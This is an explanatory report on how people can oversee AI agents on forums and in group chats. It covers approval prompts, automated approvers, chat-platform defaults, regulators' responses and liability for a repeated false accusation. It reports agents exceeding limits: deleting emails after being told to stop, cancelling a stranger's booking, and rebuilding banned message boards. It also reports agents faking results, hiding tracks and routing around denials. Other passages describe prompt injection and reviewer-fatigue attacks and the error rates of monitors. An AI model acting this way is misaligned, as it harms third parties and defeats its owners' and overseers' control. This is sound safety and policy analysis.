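After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to systematically log serious misbehaviour by agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. In May 2026, METR had already described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by faking results and trying to cover their tracks.

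METR wants investigators to find out what caused the misbehaviour and whether training had encouraged it. They would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to search the training data and run the models involved. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its own investigation at OpenAI soon afterwards had far less time and access.

The proposal is for AI companies and would not help Lena directly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites the broader formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare, which collect data on near misses as well as accidents so that investigators can look for causes across many cases. The AI Village's November emails were a near miss, since most went to addresses that the agents had invented. Sage published an account of them but changed the agents' instructions only after real people complained.

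## Approval: when an assistant must ask first

An approval step makes the agent wait for permission before it acts, whereas a log records the action afterward. If Lena's assistant had needed her approval to send her appointments to an unfamiliar page, they would have stayed on her computer until she woke up.

Requiring approval works only if software outside the model enforces the wait. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the context window. A program between the agent and its tools can hold each request until the owner answers, even if the model tries to proceed without approval.

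### Six points at which to ask

Such a program could ask at any of six moments, and each would have made a different difference on Moltbook.

| The assistant asks before | Could have stopped on Moltbook | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a skill | Enrolment by owners who read the file and disliked the remote routine | Anything the operator added to the routine later |
| Joining a room | Accounts that owners did not want | Everything the assistant read, wrote or did there |
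| Posting | Posts containing passwords, or an owner's name and phone model | Links the assistant opened |
| Sharing a class of information | Keys and email addresses in posts and private messages | Secrets in a form the software did not recognize |
| Acting on another agent's words | Visits to Zenity's test page | Changes in what the assistant wrote |
| Accepting changed instructions | The move from four-hourly to half-hourly checks | Harm under instructions that stayed the same |

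The owners on Moltbook had in effect answered the first two questions when they sent their assistants to join. A separate prompt about the room would have helped only if it had given them more information, for example that the operator could rewrite the assistant's routine at any time. Even when owners give informed approval to join a room, it remains mostly unclear which acts they would approve there. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw agent that was using a gym's booking website and found it could cancel other people's reservations. The agent tested this by cancelling the spot of the first person on the waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth to third.

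When an assistant asks for approval before each post, its owner sees the text but not what happens afterward. Lena would probably have approved "Thanks, this fixed my calendar too", and her appointments were sent out 22 seconds later. Requiring the assistant to ask before it shares certain kinds of information, such as appointments, would have caught that, because the rule applies wherever the data is sent. Software can search outgoing text for keys and passwords with the kind of patterns that Zerhoudi and colleagues used on published posts. It would have more trouble detecting a secret in ordinary words, such as an owner's plan to leave a job.

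The hardest approval rule to enforce is that an assistant must ask before acting on another agent's words, because no program can reliably tell which text in a context window led to an action. A cruder rule would require approval for any action outside the forum once a run has read strangers' posts. Zenity's links drew fewer than two visits per agent endpoint on average, so requiring approval for those visits would have caused few prompts.

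To detect changed instructions, the program only has to compare the new file with the last version the owner accepted. Moltbook's operator rewrote its files often enough that an owner would have been asked about once a week.

None of these approvals would have stopped somebody posting with a key copied from the open database.

### What each yes costs

At Moltbook's early limit of 100 comments a day, an owner who spent 15 seconds approving each one would need 25 minutes a day, or about 152 hours a year. People may answer faster. Participants in Yan's experiment took 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, the owner would need only 13 minutes a day but would hardly have time to read each comment and the post it replies to.

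Comments must also wait for the owner's approval. If the assistant spreads its comments evenly, an approval prompt arrives every 14 minutes, day and night, and an owner who sleeps for eight hours wakes up to 33 of them.

Approving the room once covers everything posted in it afterwards. A single approval on 1 February would have covered up to 2,800 comments by the end of the month.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the reviewer change an action's details or add missing context, so an owner could correct an assistant's comment instead of rejecting it.

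### How people answer prompts

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they read some requests more closely than others, though people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

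Anthropic also tested this directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An owner approving 100 comments a day would make half of those decisions after the fiftieth prompt, though with breaks that the testers may not have had.

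Anthropic sells the automated alternative. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and real owners might look harder. Low stakes don't explain the decline within a session as easily, because the stakes didn't change. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

Yan's results are more encouraging. In the experiment, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. For one group, the assistant needed approval before every action, and the group blocked 59.6% of those seven. In this group, 20.6% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, while 88.2% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight.

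There were only 18 prompts, and each described an action in plain language. More than a third of the actions overstepped the task, which probably kept people more alert than they would be with an assistant that rarely goes wrong.

Another group wrote its own standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting things, and reading private information. Participants blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were shown. Nearly half approved the public post about travelling.

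Yan doesn't establish why the rule-writers were more lenient, and added some rule-writers after random assignment had ended. But the result shows a weakness of "ask", which only postpones the decision. Someone who is sure that an assistant should never publish their whereabouts would do better to choose "never".

Poor prompts also weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, found that faults in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports had both faults. A similarly unclear prompt on a forum would show the raw request to Moltbook's server instead of the comment.

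Many people eventually stop answering approval requests one by one. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and they grant more freedom as they gain experience. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as trust, because it may only reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A program that used such approvals to learn what its owner wants would learn the wrong thing.

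Attackers could exploit the same fatigue. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary. In a group thread, a hostile agent might provoke dozens of trivial approval requests before the harmful one.

### Approvers that are programs

Claude Code's auto mode lets a model make most of these decisions. Before the agent sees a web page or file, a probe scans the contents and adds a warning if it finds planted instructions. Routine actions, such as reading a file, go through automatically, and a second model checks the rest. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

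The second model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent or a stranger's post to influence the decision. The second model could have stopped Lena's assistant without seeing the calendar tip, because the default rules block sending data to a service the user never specified.

Anthropic has published several error rates. The first three rows below come from its original tests and the last from the August experiment.

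| Material | Automated approver's errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' use | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | Missed 11% |

The 17% is nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The same problem would arise in a group thread. If an owner has told an assistant to join a forum, the approver has to guess whether that consent covers a particular link or message. In an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, the approver missed 81% of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto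 Mode Replace Human Review?*.

Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little in the August experiment. The testers caught only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two with 720 attempts at prompt injection. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's approver works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models without it. Auto-review's effect is easier to see, because 19.03% succeeded against OpenAI's model with full access and no reviewer. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would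 otherwise have succeeded.

These approvers are also spreading beyond programming. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its paid individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What happens by default when bots meet

Chat software settings decide many questions before any owner sees a prompt. OpenClaw's *Groups* says that, by default, an assistant takes part only in groups on an allow-list and replies only when somebody mentions it. However, it keeps messages that don't mention it as context for later, and it doesn't filter quoted or earlier text by sender, so the model can still receive text from people the list prevents from triggering the assistant.

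OpenClaw has become more permissive towards other bots. Its Discord documentation from June 2026 stated that the program ignored their messages by default. By late November, OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* listed Discord, Slack and Mattermost as accepting them by default, subject to the usual rules on mentions and access. An owner who had never changed this setting would have received the new behaviour with a software update, so permission was again implicit, this time without a setup step.

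The mention rule also covers some messages that don't name the assistant. A reply to the assistant counts as a mention on Discord, Slack and Telegram. On Slack, any message in a thread the assistant has already joined counts too. In OpenClaw, the assistant is also supposed to answer every accepted group request, unless the owner has allowed it to stay silent. Two assistants in one Slack thread could therefore keep answering each other without either being named.

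OpenClaw has a rate limit meant to prevent endless loops. Once two bots have exchanged more than 20 messages in 60 seconds, it ignores further messages between them for a minute. This would stop a very fast loop, but it wouldn't have interrupted the planning of Ratliff's staff outing, which averaged 1.25 messages a minute. Two bots that stayed at exactly 20 messages a minute could continue indefinitely, and at Ratliff's cost of 20 cents a message, their 1,200 messages an hour would cost $240. OpenClaw has a stricter limit of four rounds and 32 turns for its own agent group threads, where several agents respond to the same incoming message.

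Telegram is more cautious. According to its *Bot-to-bot communication*, bots normally receive no messages from one another. In May 2026, Telegram introduced a mode that developers can switch on to allow such messages, which TestingCatalog's *Telegram ships major update for AI bots and automations* (2026) describes as part of a larger release for AI bots. In a group, at least one of the two bots must have the mode on, and the message must normally be a command addressed to the other bot or a reply to it. In a private chat, both must have it on. Telegram warns that bots can fall into infinite loops and recommends limits on speed, depth and time, but leaves developers to build them.

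The same release added guest bots, which people can call into a chat by name. They see only the message that tags them and the replies to it, according to Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*. An assistant with this limit could answer a question without reading months of other agents' conversation.

None of these chat settings applied to Moltbook, which assistants visited as a website.

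### Limits that need no question

An assistant can't leak personal data it can't access, so an owner can give the agent that visits the forum its own accounts, with no access to personal files or email. OpenClaw's documentation describes a partial version of this, in which private chats keep all their tools but group chats run in a sandbox without access to files, a browser or scheduled jobs. A separate agent is safer because heartbeats, the assistant's timed runs, use the main session by default. An assistant that visits a forum during a heartbeat would still have full access.

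Credentials can expire. If Moltbook's keys had lasted seven days, any key copied on 31 January would have been useless a week later, and an assistant whose owner had forgotten about it would have stopped posting. The owner would have had to decide only once a week whether to renew the key, and doing nothing would have counted as refusing. Approvals can expire too. OpenClaw's buttons on Discord stop working after 30 minutes by default, so that an old message can't trigger an action.

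Pinned instructions are a fixed version that the assistant keeps following even after the operator publishes a new one. An assistant with a pinned copy of Moltbook's early routine would have visited six times a day instead of 48. It would also have missed the later advice to answer replies and not to post just to fill a silence. Pinning doesn't protect against instructions planted in posts, because the assistant reads new posts at every visit.

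Caps on time or spending, like the half-hour limit at Chang's dinner party, work well against rambling but much less well against leaks, because a leak takes only one message.

A room can also limit the effects its assistants have outside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, applies this idea to whole markets in which agents trade with one another. It calls such a market a sandbox economy and treats its permeability, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy, as a central design choice. For example, agents might bid for scarce resources in an auction while a barrier keeps a crash among them from spreading. A forum with a similar barrier would let assistants exchange text but not open links, spend money or use their owners' accounts during a visit. Moltbook had almost no such barrier.

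### Whether asking defeats the purpose

People buy an assistant to have less to deal with, and one that keeps asking for approval gives the work back to them. This is a valid objection to requiring approval for every action. Few owners would spend 25 minutes a day supervising comments they never asked for.

Delay is a much weaker objection to requiring approval for idle talk than for assigned tasks. Every delay inconveniences an owner who is waiting for a restaurant booking, but when no task is set, a comment can wait until morning without inconveniencing the owner. An assistant could therefore act freely on tasks its owner has set, and ask before it does anything else with the owner's accounts.

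Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This suits a programmer who is watching the screen, but not an assistant running on a heartbeat at four in the morning, when nobody is likely to be watching.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not rise with its abilities. Even a very capable assistant can be required to ask before doing certain things. On a forum like Moltbook, an owner might give informed approval once for joining, forbid the assistant from sharing passwords and private data, and require it to ask before it opens a stranger's link or accepts changed instructions. Ten such questions a week, at 15 seconds each, plus five minutes to read a changed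 file, would take seven and a half minutes, compared with 175 minutes to approve every comment. An owner is also more likely to read ten prompts than 700.

A refusal also has to cover the purpose of a step, not only the step itself. Otherwise, an assistant denied permission to open a link could ask another agent in the thread to open it and report the contents. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way to reach their goal after a denial.

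## Who should oversee: the competing answers

Somebody has to read the logs and approve or reject the actions that require approval. The owner, the site operator, the model developer, a public authority and an automated monitor could each do some of this work, and each has supporters who want it to do more.

### The owner

The owner chooses to run an assistant, benefits from it, gives it passwords and can switch it off. Nobody else has that much control over a single assistant. Meta's terms for Moltbook therefore make owners responsible, and several regulators take a similar view of organisations. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026), a law firm's survey of official responses, reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office holds organisations fully responsible for following data-protection law when they use agents. Guidance for public bodies in New South Wales calls for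 naming who is accountable for each agent and defining the limits of its authority.

An organisation can give this job to an employee who has time for it, but a person with an assistant at home usually can't. If an assistant wakes 336 times a week and reads 20 posts each time, its owner would need almost 19 hours a week to read the same 6,720 posts at ten seconds each. Many owners also struggle with the basic set-up. Freshfields cites a count by the security firm Censys of over 21,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, many of them unintentionally leaking keys and login tokens.

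Even an attentive owner may not know what they have allowed. CIPPIC's *When AI Agents Go Rogue on Your Machine*, an opinion piece from a Canadian technology-law clinic, summarizes three problems described by the legal scholar Noam Kolt. Owners can't observe an agent's decisions, they can't easily limit its judgment in advance, and the agent may serve a platform's interests instead of its owner's. On Moltbook, all three problems could arise in one night if an assistant followed a routine that the site's operator had rewritten since the owner last looked.

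This is a good reason not to expect owners to check every message, but a weaker excuse for a careless set-up. Only the owner can decide whether the assistant that visits a forum also has access to a full mailbox, and that decision takes minutes, not 19 hours a week. However, owners have less reason to prevent harm to other people, such as a false accusation by the assistant, than harm to themselves, such as a leaked password.

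### The site operator

The operator can read a whole thread and limit every participant with one rule on its server. It can enforce a limit of 100 comments a day, for example, without knowing who owns an agent or which model the agent runs on. Zerhoudi and colleagues favoured this kind of control after studying Moltbook. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, a technology columnist's account of the site's first days, likewise says that its future depends largely on whether its founder can deal with spam, cryptocurrency manipulation and false identities. The column adds that Moltbook may enable harms that mainstream social networks don't, because bad actors could use it to spread malware to users' devices.

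But overseeing agents well may hurt an operator's business. If Moltbook had counted only the agents whose owners had verified them, it would have advertised about 16,000 members in its first week instead of 1.5 million. Strict limits also reduce activity, which a new site needs to attract attention. A host like Dorothy Chang has better incentives, since she knew the owners at her dinner party and would have had to face them if something went wrong.

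Agents can also continue a conversation elsewhere, so an operator can protect its own site but can't reliably end the conversation. An assistant banned from a forum keeps access to its owner's email account and can carry on there if its instructions allow it. At OpenAI, agents created new message boards after the company rebuilt the service that held the old ones.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires operators of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks from their services, including those created by bots and fake accounts, as Aerdts (2026), a state secretary for economic affairs, told the Dutch parliament. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a forum with 2.9 million registered agents is far below it. The duty is more relevant to the big social networks and messaging services that assistants might join next.

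### The model developer

A developer can change how millions of agents behave by changing one model. If it trained the model to treat other agents' claims as unverified, every assistant using it would probably become more careful, including those whose owners never read a transcript. Developers can also make mistakes on the same scale. OpenAI believes that training its models to use an official channel taught some of them to use unofficial ones.

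According to Aerdts, the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to identify and reduce "systemic" risks, and a model's autonomy and ability to work with other software may contribute to these risks.

Developers can also influence agents through prices. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an article from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Anthropic announced extra charges for Claude Code subscribers who connected their accounts to OpenClaw. The company cited engineering constraints, not safety. Still, a higher price per heartbeat gives owners a reason to check what their agents use heartbeats for.

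A developer sees only part of what happens in a mixed thread. If ten assistants share a thread and two of them use one company's model, that company receives whatever those two read, which may include all ten assistants' posts. It doesn't receive the other eight assistants' private instructions or any record of what they did after posting, and it can't stop them.

The developer may also be unable to see its own two assistants. In the podcast *Claws and Effect*, the lawyers Forrest and Caravello note that OpenClaw can use open-source models as well as those from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An owner who runs an open-source model at home sends the developer nothing. Switching to another company's model is also cheap. CFR cites estimates that Chinese models can cost a twentieth to a fifth as much as American ones, so a developer that closely supervised its customers' assistants might lose them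 to a competitor.

### What public authorities did in 2026

A public authority can impose duties on owners, operators and developers, demand records they would prefer to keep private, and represent people who have no contract with any of them. In 2026, authorities in several countries responded to OpenClaw, mostly with advice.

Within days of Moltbook's launch, Belgium's cybersecurity centre urged OpenClaw users to install an update immediately, because attackers could run commands on a user's machine if the assistant processed web content that the attackers controlled (CCB, *Warning*, 2 February 2026). On 12 February, the Dutch data-protection authority warned of major security risks and called on people to keep such agents away from systems with private or confidential data. Aerdts repeated the advice in April. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security considered OpenClaw suitable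 only for IT experts and was drafting security criteria for agents, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*.

MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner* reports that the head of the UK's data-protection authority regarded such agents as a matter for the future, even after the Dutch warning. His own office had published a report on the subject in January. According to Freshfields, that report listed among the difficulties uncertainty about who is responsible for personal data when several companies supply parts of an agent.

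On 11 March, a vulnerability database run under China's industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw users, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The advice included limiting the assistant's exposure to the internet and giving it only the access it needs. Within a week, the Ministry of State Security published a user manual, described in MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026).

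*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (The Star, 2026) cites unnamed people who said that state-owned companies and government agencies also received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices, and that some employees could not install it on personal phones that used the company's network. Parashuraman (2026), in a Reuters item with the same headline, attributed the story to Bloomberg and could not immediately confirm it, although CFR and Freshfields later described such restrictions as fact. Meanwhile, Chinese cities were offering OpenClaw businesses free computing credits and cash rewards, according to CFR. In May, three national bodies published measures that encouraged the safe use of agents in 19 kinds of setting.

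Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD, came closest to addressing the problem of assistants talking to one another. In an alert on 16 March, the PCPD (2026) told organisations and the public to grant agents minimal access, check skills for malicious code, and keep the final say over sending data when doing so could significantly affect people. In fuller guidance in August, the PCPD (2026) warned that agents can pass inaccurate personal data to one another, whether they found it or made it up. The person concerned may then struggle to find out who holds the data or get it corrected. Under the accompanying checklist, agents that join discussions on social media must comply with Hong Kong's privacy law.

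Most of the other statements were about securing the software on a user's machine. Such security would help protect an owner's passwords but do little about what an assistant writes in a thread. No authority seems to have announced a penalty against Moltbook for leaving its database open, and consumer-protection bodies seem to have said little about Moltbook or OpenClaw.

### Why a regulator arrives late

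Moltbook became famous within a week, while the EU's new rules on defective products will start to apply more than two years after lawmakers adopted them. Regulators can enforce existing laws sooner, but they need staff. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that the Dutch data-protection authority has a budget of about €53.5 million for 2026 and estimates that it needs €69 million to carry out its legal duties.

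Private use also falls partly outside the rules, because EU data-protection law exempts purely personal or household activities. In a 2003 case about a Swedish church volunteer's web pages, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not cover personal details published online for anyone to read. An owner whose assistant names people on a public forum therefore probably can't rely on the exemption, but a family's use of assistants in a closed group chat may well be exempt.

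The AI Act leaves a similar gap. Aerdts told parliament that an agent able to send emails or post replies online by itself must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. The company that supplies the agent must ensure this. The rule does not cover what one assistant may tell another.

### Automated monitors

Only a software overseer can read everything agents write as fast as they write it. Draft Chinese guidelines from March, summarized by Freshfields, advise individual owners to watch their agents' traffic for unusual behaviour and cap the resources those agents use. Companies should scan their networks for unapproved agents, according to the draft.

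Some of these monitors are simple programs that count messages or check addresses. They don't have a language model's faults, but they can't interpret a conversation. A monitor that interprets conversations has to be a language model itself, and it may make the same mistakes as the agents it watches. At Anthropic's shop, the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, and both were ready to agree to an illegal contract for onions.

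The value of a second monitor depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous messages. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they run on the same model and miss the same messages, together they still miss 10%. Most real pairs will fall in between, which is a good reason to use models from different developers.

A monitor doesn't remove the need for a responsible person. The PCPD's August guidance stresses that AI agents are not legal persons and that the organisation using one remains accountable.

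### Who pays for a repeated lie

Suppose a stranger's agent falsely claims on a public forum that Jonas, a real accountant, steals from his clients. While Lena is asleep, the assistant that manages her calendar reads the post and repeats the accusation in a comment. One of Jonas's clients sees the comment and leaves, which costs Jonas €6,000.

Jonas might first argue that the assistant was Lena's agent in the legal sense. In common-law countries such as Canada and England, a person who authorizes an agent to act for them is bound by what the agent does within that authority. According to CIPPIC, Canadian courts look for consent, authority to affect the person's legal position, and control over the agent. An AI agent doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions, because it can't be a legal person and makes choices that its owner often can't observe.

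Even if that argument failed, Lena might not be protected, because a court could treat the assistant as her tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that CIPPIC discusses, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. A tribunal in British Columbia called this a "remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

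CIPPIC concludes from a small-claims decision about Air Canada's chatbot that organisations are responsible for the consequences of the agents they deploy. That is a broad reading of the decision, which does not bind other courts. Air Canada also ran the chatbot on its own site for its own customers, whereas Lena's assistant repeated one stranger's words about another on a site she didn't run.

The Air Canada ruling was based on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. To win in negligence, Jonas would have to show that Lena owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. He could argue that a careful owner would have stopped the assistant from making accusations about named people. The regulators' warnings might help him, because a court could use them to judge what owners could have known by then. Lena could reply that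 the client might have left after seeing the original post, and that courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

Defamation, the law on false statements that damage a reputation, is a more natural claim. In many countries, a person can be liable for repeating someone else's false accusation. It is much less clear whether Lena "published" a comment she neither wrote nor saw. Jonas would have a simpler case against the stranger if he could identify them and prove they had told their agent to accuse him.

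The forum's operator probably wouldn't owe Jonas anything at first. EU law generally protects a provider that stores other people's posts, as long as it doesn't know a post is illegal and removes the post quickly once it does. After Jonas complains, the operator has to act or risk losing that protection. The operator would also find the protection harder to claim if its own routine had included instructions for agents to repeat accusations, because it would no longer be merely storing posts.

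### What the EU's new directive adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers harm from defective products, expressly treats software as a product for the first time. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts will be able to consider how an AI product continues to learn, how it interacts with other products and how secure it is against attack.

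The revised EU Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. By June, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. In countries that miss the deadline, people generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

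Jonas couldn't recover his €6,000 under the directive, which covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Jonas might have a claim if the accusation gave him a medically recognized psychological illness, but he would still have to show that a software defect caused it.

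He would also have to find a company to sue. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include OpenClaw. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for it, as can the provider of a commercial AI system. Information isn't a product, so the false post wouldn't count as one. Lena is unlikely to be liable because she uses the assistant but doesn't sell it.

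The new rules on evidence could be more useful to people in other cases, such as an owner whose assistant wiped the family photographs. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, to presume that the product was defective. The company then has to prove otherwise, which would be difficult for a developer that has deleted its logs.

A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to deal with problems in ordinary national law, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Proving who caused an AI system's error therefore remains a matter for each country's courts. In October 2026, centrist parties in the European Parliament disagreed about whether to bring AI liability rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member who wanted the rules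 argued that a dangerous product does not count as innovative.

The UK is moving more slowly. On 8 October its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products, but Legal 500 expects the final report only in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

### Dividing the duties

Several parties can be liable for harm caused by a network like Moltbook, even if none of them controls all of it. Courts often hold several people liable for the same loss, and under the new directive an injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then recover a share from the others. Some observers of Moltbook have concluded that no single party is responsible for such a network. This is fair as a description of who controls it, since nobody could see, understand and stop everything that happened there.

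Dividing the work of preventing harm is harder. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies that contribute to an AI system, and the case for new European legislation. In its voluntary framework for agents, Singapore asks organisations to settle this themselves by clearly allocating responsibility. China's computer emergency team wrote its OpenClaw guide for ordinary users, cloud providers, developers and companies.

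Existing legal roles don't always fit. Data-protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. When Lena's assistant repeated the accusation, Lena had chosen to install the skill, but the operator had written the routine that prompted the visit, so either both of them decided to use Jonas's name or, arguably, neither did.

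A more practical approach is to give each duty to whoever can carry it out. Here is how that might work for the accusation against Jonas.

| Who | Duty | What it would have meant for Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Limit what the assistant may access and publish | Lena forbids comments about named people |
| Site operator | Provide a way to complain, remove harmful posts and trace copies | The forum deletes the post and Lena's assistant's comment, and alerts the owners of other agents that repeated it |
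| Model developer | Train the model to be wary of other agents' claims | The assistant leaves the accusation out |
| Automated monitor | Flag risky messages for a named person to check | The forum holds both accusations until a moderator has read them |
| Public authority | Set minimum duties, obtain records and enforce compensation | A court orders the forum to reveal who owns the first agent |

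The monitor in this scheme needs its own owner, and the forum is the most sensible choice. The monitor could detect an accusation against a named person but could rarely determine whether it was true, so a moderator has to read it.

If the work is split, each party may assume that another has dealt with the problem. Even at OpenAI, which held nearly all these roles itself, staff who saw the message board didn't get the warning to the people who could have acted on it. Jonas needs one place to complain, even if five parties share the blame. The site operator is the obvious choice, because Jonas can see which forum published the accusation but can't tell who owns the agents or which models they use.
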